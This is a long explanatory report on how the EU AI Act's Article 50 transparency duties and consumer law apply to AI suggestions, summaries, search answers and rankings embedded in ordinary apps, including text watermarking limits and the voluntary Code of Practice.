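# Disclosure duties for AI-generated suggestions, summaries and rankings in ordinary software

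## AI output outside the chat window and the ways to disclose it

Embedded AI elements are AI output that appears inside ordinary software, outside any chat window. For example, an email program offers a complete reply, a shop condenses a thousand reviews into one paragraph, and a phone rewrites a news alert. Search engines have completed people's queries for many years, but most other elements took their present form in 2023 or later, when companies began to build large language models (systems trained on text to generate text) into products people already used.

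A disclosure duty legally requires a company to tell people something about AI output, usually that a machine produced it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed such duties since 2 August 2026. Consumer protection law, which is older, applies to some of the same cases because it forbids companies to mislead buyers, whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

### Six elements on one phone

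The example screen is an imaginary phone that shows six embedded AI elements at once. Each has a counterpart in real products.

1. Search-box completion. Someone types a few letters and the search engine offers ways to finish the query. Google lists the inputs on its help page: searches that people have really made, the language and location of the query, current trends, and the user's own past searches. The user sees a short list of phrases under the box. In May 2026 the company introduced a new search box whose AI-powered suggestions, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, "go beyond autocomplete".
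2. Suggested reply. Gmail takes the conversation so far and drafts a one-click answer in the user's own tone and style, as Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes it. By the company's account in Fortune (2026), the material for such personalized drafts includes past emails, down to the user's usual greetings and sign-offs. The draft appears at the bottom of the thread, where the user can edit, send or ignore it.
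3. News notification summary. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, takes long or stacked notifications and condenses them so that Apple's customers can scan them for key details. For news apps the result is a line or two in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", a format that MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes.
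4. Generated answer above search results. The best-known case is Google's AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, explain that a custom version of Gemini, Google's language model, works together with the ordinary ranking system and composes an answer from web pages. The user sees a passage of prose at the top of the page, with links to the pages it cites.
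5. Product review summary. The input is the text of customers' reviews, and the output, in the words of Amazon (2023), is "a short paragraph" on the features and feelings that reviewers mention often. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, shows the layout: a bold heading, "Customers say", then the paragraph, then the line "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews".
6. Ranked list with a one-line reason. A shopping or video app predicts from past activity what the user will choose, puts its existing items in that order, and adds a line such as "Because you bought hiking boots". A programmer may have written that line as a template, or a language model may have composed it on the spot. The user cannot tell which.

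Some of these features reach more people than any chatbot. Google's chief executive said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026). How often those users see an overview depends on what they search for. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and received an overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions. The overall share is similar in real browsing. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that about 18% of Google searches produced an overview among 900 US adults whose web use the Pew Research Center recorded in March 2025.

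### What sets them apart from a chatbot

A person who opens a chatbot has chosen to interact with a machine, and the machine produces everything in the window except the person's own words. Very little of this is true of the example screen.

Users often get AI output they did not ask for. Google puts AI Overviews into the default search page, so someone who wanted a list of links gets a composed answer first. Xu and colleagues think that many of these readers may not realize a machine wrote it. That is plausible but untested, because they collected search pages with an automated browser and interviewed nobody. Google already displays a kind of label, the words "AI Overview", next to each answer, and the researchers' software used those words to locate the answers. But the page doesn't show whether readers notice and understand the label. In other cases users did consent, but possibly long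 ago. Apple asks owners whether they want news summaries when they install the update, and after that the summaries arrive automatically.

The elements are also short. A chatbot has room to hedge, explain and list its sources, but a notification summary fits perhaps a dozen words, and a proper caveat would be longer than the summary itself. Even the generated answer is shortened on a phone, where, as Chapekis and colleagues point out, the screen may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

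AI-generated text also appears next to text from other sources. The review summary sits directly above reviews that customers wrote, and the search answer sits above links to other people's pages. Nothing in the prose itself shows which sentences a machine wrote, so readers can tell them apart only by headings, typefaces and small print.

Disclosure is hardest when AI output appears under someone else's name. A news notification carries the name of the news app, so a reader who sees a false headline there will reasonably blame the newsroom. This happened to the BBC. After it complained that Apple's software had garbled its headlines, Apple promised an update to make clear when the text was a summary, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). Later in January 2025, Apple withdrew summaries for news apps. It restored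 them in iOS 26, the next version of its phone software, in italics and with a notice. "Customers say" is a milder example, because no customer wrote the sentence that follows, and the small line underneath has to correct the impression that one did.

A suggested email reply is an even more unusual case because two people read it. The sender already knows that software drafted it, so a label next to the suggestion is unnecessary for them, and the recipient never sees that label. A label inside the email would inform the recipient, but it would also mark a message that the sender may have read, approved and meant.

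The distinction between these elements and chat is also not always clear. Since May 2026, a user can type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and move into a conversation with AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. The distinction matters in EU law because one of the duties in Article 50 covers only systems that interact directly with people.

### Four things a company can disclose

"Disclosure" can mean several things. A notice on the example screen could tell the user that a machine generated the text, why items are ranked as they are, that a commercial interest is involved, or that errors are likely. A user who knows one of these still knows little about the others.

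The simplest disclosure is that software produced or altered the text. Amazon's label, "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews", is better than most because it also identifies the source material. It does not indicate whether the paragraph is a fair summary of the reviews.

A ranking explanation states why items appear in the order shown, which is different from disclosing that AI was involved. A user can know that an algorithm arranged a list without knowing what it was optimizing for, and a reason such as "Because you bought hiking boots" doesn't reveal whether a model wrote it. EU law also separates the two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), its non-binding guidance on Article 50, describe online platforms' duty to explain their main ranking parameters as coming from a different statute and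 having a different purpose.

Commercial interest means that someone paid for what the user sees or profits from it. If the seller of a rucksack bought second place in the ranked list, the line about hiking boots could be true and the user would still lack the most important fact, which is that the seller paid for the placement. Xu and colleagues found that Google's sponsored advertisements still appear on pages with an AI Overview, sometimes above the overview. Readers of those pages need one notice to recognize the advertisement and another to recognize the machine-written answer.

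The last is likely error, which people most often confuse with origin. Apple discloses the two separately. When an owner first turns on news summaries, Apple shows a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to the technology site Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. The individual notifications carry only the origin notice, so an owner who sees a startling headline months later is told that Apple's software wrote it but not reminded that it may be wrong.

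The audio version of Mohan's (2026) post *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* carries the notice "This content is generated by Google AI. Generative AI is experimental". The first sentence discloses the content's origin, and the second implies that it may contain errors without saying so directly. The Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle instead pairs disclosure with reassurance. Its article *Google's AI Overviews Hits 2 Billion Users* has the notice "Summary is AI-generated, newsroom-reviewed" above the key points.

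Knowing that AI produced a text is at best a rough guide to whether it contains errors. Xu and colleagues broke the AI Overviews they had collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. They found that 11.0% were unsupported. In 4.1% of cases the claim conflicted with the cited page, and in another 7.0% the text their software could retrieve did not address the point. The second group probably includes some claims whose support was in text the software failed to retrieve, and an unsupported claim can still be true. The heading "AI Overview" appears above supported and unsupported claims alike, so it doesn't help readers decide which sentences to check.

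### Labels for people, marks for software

The notices discussed so far are meant for people. An origin label is a notice people can see or hear saying that AI made or altered the content. A machine-readable mark is a watermark, metadata or a similar signal that software can detect but a reader normally cannot see. Both disclose origin, and legislators and journalists often call both "labeling", which causes much confusion.

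Google's SynthID is a watermark that Pichai describes as "invisible to the naked eye." He reports that it is now in over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. People can use a detector in the Gemini app to check whether a picture carries it. Pichai's count does not include text, which is all the example screen contains.

Anyone who looks at the screen can see a label, but an invisible mark tells a reader nothing until somebody runs a detector, and people rarely do that unless they already suspect the content. The European Commission accepts this limitation for the duty to mark AI-generated content. Information under that duty is due at a person's "first exposure", which the Commission takes to mean the moment when the person wants to verify the content and opens the detection tool. For the separate duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI, the Commission considers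 an invisible mark insufficient on its own.

Machine-readable marks are still useful because platforms and researchers can scan millions of items for them, which no one could do by reading labels. Software can also turn a mark into a visible notice, and Google is moving in that direction by extending SynthID checks to Search and Chrome. But without a visible label, a watermarked suggested reply looks the same to the user as one with no watermark.

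### Scrutiny, overreliance and the purpose of a label

The terms "scrutiny" and "overreliance" help in judging whether these disclosures work. Scrutiny means checking AI output in ways an observer could record, such as opening a source, catching an error, editing or rejecting a suggestion, or spending time on it. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Little scrutiny makes overreliance more likely, but accepting a correct answer without checking it is not overreliance and does the person no harm.

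People rarely check an AI-generated search answer by opening its sources. In the Pew data, they clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% without one. Chapekis and colleagues call these associations because the searches that trigger an overview differ from those that do not, but the gaps remained after they controlled for query type and individual users' habits. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 38%, which supports a causal interpretation.

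None of these figures measures overreliance, since someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol and leaves satisfied has behaved sensibly. Similarly, Google told Fortune that 70% of business users of its drafting tool Help Me Write took the suggestion, but that could mean either that the drafts are good or that people accept them without checking. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to know which outputs were wrong and what people did with them.

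The official case for telling people about AI rests on this behavior. In paragraph 28 of its guidelines, which concerns systems that interact directly with people, the Commission says the notice should help people make informed decisions about the output, avoid overreliance, and calibrate their trust. Calibrating trust means believing output about as far as it deserves, which is harder to achieve than making people warier. A reader who sees "AI-generated" and believes the whole paragraph a little less also doubts the sentences that were right. For a label to do what the Commission hopes, people must notice it in the second or two they give a notification, learn something new from it, and then check more than they otherwise would, especially where the output is wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether a few words beside a summary or suggestion can have these effects.

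## When an embedded feature counts as interacting with AI under EU law

The European Commission's reasoning about overreliance and trust concerns one duty in Article 50 of the AI Act, which is to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. That duty probably does not cover most of the example screen. The Act does not define "interacting". A chatbot plainly interacts with the person typing into it, but a summary that appears on a locked phone fits the term much less naturally.

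### Four duties and who owes them

Two of the four duties in Article 50 apply to providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious (current wording in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to add a machine-readable mark to the output.

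The other two duties apply to deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal non-professional purposes. Article 50(3) covers emotion recognition and biometric categorization, which do not occur on the example screen. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. One product can trigger several duties at once. For all the duties, Article 50(5) requires that the information be clear and distinguishable and that people get it no later than their first interaction or exposure.

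Google, Apple and Amazon are the providers of the features on the example screen because they offer them under their own names. The Act applies to these American companies because it covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The BBC was neither provider nor deployer of the software that garbled its headlines, since it had no authority over how Apple used that software. A shop that buys a review summarizer from another company is a harder case. If the shop modifies the system, for instance by training it on new data, and then puts it into service under its own name, the Commission treats the shop as the provider of a new system. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises companies to check whether rebranding alone could also make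 them providers.

All four duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one postponement. The Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers of generative systems that were already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists this amending law as in force in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the postponement does not extend to systems that interact with people. Google introduced AI Overviews long before August, so if they count as interactive, it had to notify users from 2 August and mark the output from 2 December.

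A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower.

Each member state's market surveillance authority is primarily responsible for enforcement. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, the AI Office, part of the Commission, takes over if the same company provides both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, or if the AI is built into one of the very large platforms or search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Omnibus added the second ground, and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence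 authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the Office's exclusive competence from 2 August 2026. AI Overviews appear to meet both conditions, because Google makes Gemini and its search engine is designated under the Act. The Commission would then be applying its own guidelines to a very widely used feature. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can lodge a complaint. In Reed Smith's experience, though, scrutiny of synthetic content still comes mainly from consumer and data protection authorities.

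### The status of the guidelines

Most of what is known about the reach of Article 50(1) comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, distinguishes the Act from these guidelines and from a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance. Because the Code covers the marking and labeling of content, a provider who is unsure whether a feature is interactive has only the statute and the guidelines to consult. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question authoritatively, but the guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes. A company that departs from them should expect to have to defend its reading.

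The European Commission published draft guidelines on the AI Act's transparency obligations on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June, according to its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026). It released the final content on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the July text is clearer than the draft about the territorial reach of the duties, who owes them and how they apply to AI agents.

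The July text was not yet applicable, although lawyers called it final. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the European Commission said that it would adopt the guidelines once all language versions were ready and that they would apply only from then. For about three months, companies therefore had binding duties while the guidelines were not yet in effect. The Commission's download page, last updated on 5 November, now offers the translations. The Official Journal published the guidelines on 12 November as C/2026/6005, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026). The July wording is a good guide to the rules because the July decision approved the content and left translation and adoption for later, but exact quotations should come from the Official Journal.

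### The four tests

In paragraph 30 of the July text, the Commission divides Article 50(1) into four conditions. The product must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with a natural person, meaning a human being.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. Almost everything on the example screen qualifies. Simple automation does not, and the Commission's examples include out-of-office emails and quick message answers that follow fixed rules. Buttons reading "Yes", "No" and "Thanks" would need no notice if fixed rules selected them. A fixed template that prints "Because you bought hiking boots" is not AI either, although the system that ranked the items probably is.

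Most of the difficult cases depend on whether the feature interacts with a person. The Commission requires that the system be capable of a two-way exchange with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". People should be able to give the system input through text, speech or a physical action, and it should be able to respond with output that fits the context. One prompt and one reply are enough. The human does not have to start the exchange, because AI content that elicits a human response can also count. A gate that scans faces only collects data, and a spam filter at most receives one-time feedback, so neither interacts with anybody.

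An exchange is usually direct if it happens in real time or close to it and no other person passes on the output. If a customer service employee consults an AI tool and then writes to a customer, the customer has not interacted with AI. The Commission says a company cannot avoid the duty just because a human could have stepped in or reviewed the output. When a service mixes AI answers with human ones, the provider must disclose the AI answers, unless humans acting as the customer's main correspondents have properly reviewed and sent them. The fourth condition excludes exchanges between machines and rarely matters on a phone.

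After paragraph 31, the Commission lists examples of what it considers outside Article 50(1). They include recommender systems, automated translation and transcription, auto-completion of text and code, and search that retrieves information "without generating or modifying content". They also include backend decision support, where the user sees the output but cannot interact directly with the system. Other examples include virtual try-on tools for shoppers and "single-turn route-planning tools".

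The route planner is hard to reconcile with paragraph 30. Someone enters a destination and the planner returns a route for that person, which looks like one prompt and one reply. Perhaps the Commission regards a route as a calculated result rather than a conversational reply, and takes "responsive" to mean more than producing output on request. But the Commission does not explain the entry, and a company could describe many single-turn features as tools of the same kind.

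### What the tests mean for the example screen

The Commission's list directly covers search-box completion and the ranking of items. The other results are inferences from the four tests, and a regulator or court could disagree.

| Element | Does Article 50(1) apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search-box completion | No | Guidelines: auto-completion is excluded |
| Suggested reply | Probably not to the sender; not to the recipient if the sender passes it on | Inference for the sender; guidelines on indirect interaction for the recipient |
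| News notification summary | Probably not | Inference |
| Generated answer above search results | Probably yes | Inference |
| Product review summary | Probably not | Inference |
| Ranked list with a one-line reason | Not to the ranking; probably not to the reason | Guidelines for the ranking; inference for the reason |

Even the two clear exclusions have limits. The Commission does not say where auto-completion ends, and Google advertises AI-powered search suggestions that go beyond autocomplete. A suggestion that only proposes wording for the query still looks like auto-completion, however advanced the model behind it. A search box that answered the question or asked one back would be doing more than auto-completion.

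The Commission says only that recommender systems "in principle" do not interact directly with users. A shopping app would be close to a chatbot if it accepted the instruction "show me cheaper ones", reordered the list and commented on the result. An ordinary ranked list does not allow this kind of exchange because the shopper cannot reply, even if a language model wrote the reason under each item.

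### Summaries nobody asked for

The argument for treating a notification summary as an interaction starts from the Commission's view that an AI system can initiate one. The summary appears without being requested and prompts the phone's owner to decide whether to tap it. But tapping opens the news app and sends nothing to the system that wrote the summary, and the owner cannot question that system, so there is no two-way exchange. The closest entry on the Commission's list is decision support whose user only sees the output. The match is imperfect because that entry refers to "backend" systems, while the summary appears on the owner's lock screen.

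A product review summary is even further from an interaction. The software generates it from other people's reviews, and the shopper only opens the page. If opening a page counted as input because it is a physical action, every web page with AI-generated text would be interacting with its readers. Providers would then have to inform readers about almost all AI text, and the limits that Article 50(4) places on labeling text would make little sense.

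A small design change could reverse either result. If Apple let owners ask a follow-up question about a summarized headline, or a shop let customers ask questions about its reviews, people would receive replies to their own input. The provider would then have to give them a notice for that exchange.

This outcome fits poorly with the purpose of the duty, which the Commission justifies by the danger of overreliance. Readers of the garbled BBC headlines had not asked a machine for anything and had little reason to suspect that one had written the text, so they could easily rely on it when it was wrong. Yet Article 50(1) probably does not cover them, so Apple's notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" is probably voluntary under that provision. Whether the rules on AI-generated content require anything more is a separate question.

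### Suggested replies and the people who receive them

For the sender, a suggested reply falls between auto-completion, which is excluded, and a writing assistant, which is probably covered. Gmail drafts the reply without an instruction, so auto-completion is the closer match, although the Commission may have been thinking more of completing a sentence than of drafting a whole email. With Google's Help Me Write, the user enters one prompt and receives one text in response, so Article 50(1) probably applies.

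The recipient's position is clearer because the Commission excludes cases in which another person, not the AI system, makes the output available. A friend who receives an email that Gmail drafted and the sender chose to send has therefore interacted with the sender. The sender owes no notice under Article 50(1) in any case, because that duty binds only providers.

This reasoning is slightly weaker for one-click replies. In its passage on services that mix AI and human answers, the Commission exempts outputs that humans have "properly reviewed and sent", and someone who taps a reply without reading it has not reviewed it. It is unclear whether that condition extends to private email. If it did, Google's duty would depend on how carefully each user reads, which Google cannot know when it designs the product.

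The answer changes when software sends the message itself. The Commission wants an AI agent that manages someone's correspondence to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. One of the Commission's examples is an agent's email with an AI label at the top. Whether the recipient sees a notice could therefore depend on whether a person or the agent sent the email, even if the text is the same.

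### The generated search answer

An AI Overview does not qualify for the search exclusion, because Google's system composes new prose. It must still meet all four conditions to fall within Article 50(1), but they fit rather well. The user types a question, and an AI system responds almost at once with text written for that question, with no other person in between. The user can also ask a follow-up question in AI Mode, which makes it harder to argue that no exchange is possible.

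Google could counter that the user typed the query into a search engine and may have wanted only links, and that the system added the overview automatically. It could also point out that route planners answer single queries too, and the Commission excludes them.

The purpose of the law could support a narrow reading too. Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by the technology trade association CCIA, describes part of Article 50's aim as disclosing whether a user is dealing with a living being or with an AI system that imitates human or animal characteristics, which a paragraph of search results does not do. The Commission, however, describes a wider purpose that includes reducing misinformation as well as impersonation and, for interactive systems, avoiding overreliance. On that account, people should know when a confident answer at the top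 of a search page comes from AI.

AI Overviews are probably covered. This is an inference, because the Commission does not list generated search answers in either its examples of interactive systems or its exclusions.

Legal commentary helps only indirectly because discussion of AI search answers has centered on liability. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ruled that Google can be liable for false information in AI Overviews, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. MediaLaws' *The Munich Ruling on Google AI Overviews* contrasts a traditional search engine, which indexes other people's content and leaves users to visit the source, with an overview that merges fragments of several sources into one authoritative-looking answer. The Commission draws much the same line between retrieving and generating. The contrast supports the view that the search exclusion does not apply, but a company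 can be liable for a false statement whether or not the reader interacted with anything.

Reed Smith argues that AI interaction and AI-generated content, which the Commission treats as distinct categories, will often overlap. The firm criticizes the guidelines for not fully explaining whether one disclosure can satisfy two duties. Its examples are voice agents, customer service tools and AI assistants, but a search answer is also both a reply to a person and a piece of generated text.

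### When the use of AI is obvious

If AI Overviews are interactive, Google must tell users about the AI unless, under the Act's test, it would already be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission takes this standard from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. A provider first has to identify the people likely to use the system, including foreseeable users outside its target group, and then ask what an average member of that audience would recognize in the circumstances. If the likely users include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must assume less knowledge and attention.

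The Commission wants to keep the exception narrow because it deprives people of transparency, according to its question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. In its guidelines, the Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It rejects the argument that people now generally know AI exists, since they may still fail to recognize it in a particular exchange. Its examples of obvious AI include coding assistants available only to professional developers and internal assistants for trained staff. Some consumer products also qualify, such as AI in a home appliance that only helps operate the appliance, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game.

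The Commission writes that a provider cannot rely on the exception for obvious AI when the general public can use the system and that public includes vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious. Nearly every popular app has such users, so little of the exception remains for most phone software. The Act's wording is milder because it refers to a reasonably informed and attentive person, and the Court of Justice might interpret the exception more broadly than the Commission does.

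With a search answer, it is also unclear what exactly has to be obvious. A reader can know that a search engine is a machine and still assume that it copied the paragraph from a page a human wrote. Google could argue that knowing it is a machine is enough, since the Commission describes the required information as the "artificial, non-human nature" of whatever the person is interacting with. But one of the Commission's examples supports requiring a notice when readers could make that assumption. In that example, the exception does not cover chatbots embedded in online platforms when users receive replies to queries that "they may perceive as human-generated". The example concerns chatbots, so it does not decide the matter for search.

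This argument matters little to Google as long as the label "AI Overview" appears above each answer, because the Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction sufficient in most cases. It would matter much more to a search engine that displayed generated answers in the same style as its ordinary results, with no heading.

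## Marking and labeling AI-written summaries and snippets in the EU

Article 50(2) covers AI systems that generate text, whether or not the reader can reply. It may therefore apply to Apple's notification summaries and Amazon's review summaries, even though they probably escape the duty to announce an interaction. Article 50(2) requires only a machine-readable mark. Visible labels on AI-written text fall under Article 50(4), which covers a much narrower class of publications.

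### From generated text to a detection result

Suppose a search engine's model writes a 250-word answer to a question about tax. The provider marks the text during or after generation, or relies on a mark that the model's maker has already built in. Readers can't see the mark, but the provider also offers a tool that detects it. A reader who doubts where the answer came from can paste it into the tool, which reports in plain language whether the provider's system generated it.

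The European Commission treats marking and detection as two parts of one duty, so a provider that marks its text must also give others a way to read the mark. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) says a compulsory detection tool goes beyond the Act's express marking obligation. The Commission's reading seems better, because Article 50(2) also requires output to be "detectable" as artificial, and a mark that only the provider can read does not help anyone else identify the text as artificial.

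The provider doesn't have to show any of this on screen. Article 50(5) sets the deadline at a person's first exposure, which paragraph 77 of the guidelines ties to the moment when someone decides to verify the content, rather than when the text appears. According to the Commission, the provider must then give the result of the detection. If nobody decides to verify an AI-written tax answer, the provider never has to disclose anything.

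That is a strained reading of "exposure", and the Commission does not apply it consistently. In paragraph 143, which covers both generated content and public-interest text, it describes exposure as any moment when a person is reasonably likely to come across the output and perceive the disclosure, but people do not perceive a watermark just by coming across it. Still, the structure of Article 50 supports paragraph 77, because requiring a visible notice on all generated text would make the limits in Article 50(4) pointless.

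Providers may choose to add visible labels. The Commission also encourages, but does not require, platforms to read the marks and tell their users what they find. For now, people who check text as part of their work, such as regulators, researchers and journalists, are probably best placed to benefit from Article 50(2). The Commission lists all three groups among its beneficiaries.

### Summaries, edits and translations

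Much of the text processed by AI does not need to be marked. Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing, which the Commission defines as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. It also exempts systems that do not substantially alter the deployer's input or its meaning. For both exemptions, the Commission considers whether changes affect the content's "meaning, style or intent".

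Under this test, spell-checking, grammar correction and light polishing are exempt, but summaries and paraphrasing that changes a text's style, structure and meaning are not. If one writing assistant does both kinds of work, its provider has to mark only the substantial rewriting. A button that cuts a draft email in half probably isn't exempt, since the Commission gives structural changes as an example of edits that go too far.

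The Commission moved AI translations from the marking duty to the exemptions between the May 2026 draft of its guidelines and the July text. According to Covington (2026), the draft grouped translations with summaries as substantive changes that require marking. Conventus Law likewise reports that the draft named a translation tool among the single-purpose systems that the duty covers. The July text lists translations beside grammar correction as exempt, and lawyers read it that way, including those at the Irish firm William Fry in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). The Commission also reclassified colorizing black-and-white pictures from a substantive change to a minor edit.

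Translation is probably treated more leniently because a translator tries to keep the whole meaning, while anyone who summarizes has to drop most of the text. The distinction depends on the type of operation and hardly at all on accuracy, so a completely faithful summary needs a mark even though a bad translation that reverses a sentence's meaning can go without one. However, the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment of whether an alteration is substantial, so a translation tool that rewrites freely might lose its exemption. A phone that condenses a French news alert and displays the result in German has still produced a summary.

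The Commission counts content as synthetic even if part of it is human-made, so a provider must still mark an AI-written review summary that includes phrases from customers.

### Where a one-sentence summary falls

The Commission excludes very short outputs from Article 50(2). Its examples are single words, image captions, alt-text (picture descriptions that screen-reading software speaks aloud), user-interface labels, icon-sized graphics and data labels. It sets no word limit, and its general description, "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters", would cover most sentences if read literally.

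A company could argue that the exclusion must cover more than single words, because many image captions are full sentences, and that a notification summary such as "Storm closes two bridges; trains suspended until Friday" is no longer than a typical caption. The argument is reasonable with respect to length.

The Commission's reason for the exclusion suggests that it does not cover AI-written news summaries. In paragraph 67, the Commission explains that the duty does not target content unrelated to the aim of preventing deception, which people do not perceive or are not meant to interpret, verify or act upon. Captions and button labels fit this description poorly, since people do read them. A news summary does not fit it at all, because readers are meant to interpret it and may act on it, for example by cancelling a trip. The Commission also lists AI-generated summaries among the changes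 that require marking, and gives no minimum length.

The more natural reading is that the exclusion covers only text that labels something else, such as a picture, a button or a column of figures. A sentence that makes its own claim would then need a mark, however short. This is an inference, and commentators have not settled the question. The law firms William Fry and Paul, Weiss both repeat the Commission's examples of captions and labels without saying whether the exclusion covers whole sentences.

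In practice the answer matters less than it should, because nobody has a reliable way to mark one sentence of plain text.

### Why short text is hard to mark

An image file can carry a hidden mark in its metadata or in tiny changes to its pixels. When someone copies a sentence out of an app as plain text, only the characters are copied, so the mark has to be hidden in the choice of words.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many steps several tokens would work equally well. One common kind of text watermark uses a secret key to select a favored half of the vocabulary at each step, and the software nudges the model toward that half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the favored tokens. They should make up about 50% of unmarked text, so a clear surplus suggests that the text is watermarked.

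How clear the surplus is depends on length. Suppose, for illustration, that the nudge raises the favored share to 60%. A text of 200 tokens will then contain about 120 favored ones, and unmarked text reaches that count by chance only about 0.3% of the time. A 20-token notification will contain about 12, which unmarked text reaches about a quarter of the time. The general rule is that the surplus grows in proportion to the number of tokens, n, while random variation grows only with its square root. If p is the favored share, the surplus measured in standard deviations is

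z = (p − 0.5)√n / 0.5,

which comes to 2.8 for the longer text and 0.9 for the shorter one. A stronger nudge would help, but it would also push the model toward odd wording. And a news summary leaves little to nudge, because the names, places and numbers have to stay as they are.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets the EU's working threshold for "very short text" at under 200 tokens, which the law firm Paul, Weiss puts at roughly 150 words. According to the code, text below that length in many cases cannot carry a watermark with even basic reliability. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

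Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to watermark text just above the threshold, but accept that the mark may be less reliable than in very long text. They do not attach an error rate to "basic", so the threshold does not show how often a detector would mistake human writing for AI output. Signatories have to measure such errors themselves, on texts of different lengths, and may use their own tests until recognized benchmarks exist. They must also check whether the mark survives word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation, which is hard to achieve in 200 tokens.

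### What the Code commits its signatories to

The voluntary Code is the closest thing the EU has to an official standard for marking text. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. On 8 July 2026 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code adequately covers the duties to mark generated content and to label deep fakes and public-interest text. *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by the law firm Morais Leitão, reports that the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, endorsed that assessment the next day. Around 190 organizations had signed the Code by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss.

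Signing the Code affects how regulators treat a company more than it affects the company's legal duties. The Commission says that authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures, and may count those measures in a signatory's favor when setting a fine. A company that has not signed must show that it complies in other ways, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and should expect more requests for information. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) points out that signing does not guarantee compliance.

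Bontcheva and colleagues ask for both digitally signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio and video. They accept a watermark alone on plain text because it cannot carry metadata. They waive the watermark for plain text under 200 tokens, which leaves such text with no compulsory layer of marking.

A provider could still log everything its system writes, so that someone could later look up a suspicious sentence. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes an earlier draft of the Code that let providers rely on logging or fingerprinting (storing a compact description of each output) where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable. In the final version, Bontcheva and colleagues make both techniques optional and insufficient on their own. This is a little odd for short text, since a log might identify a twelve-word summary that no watermark could. But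 there is a good argument for caution, because a log of suggested replies would store drafts for people's private email. The Code gives users control over what a provider logs and how long it keeps the data.

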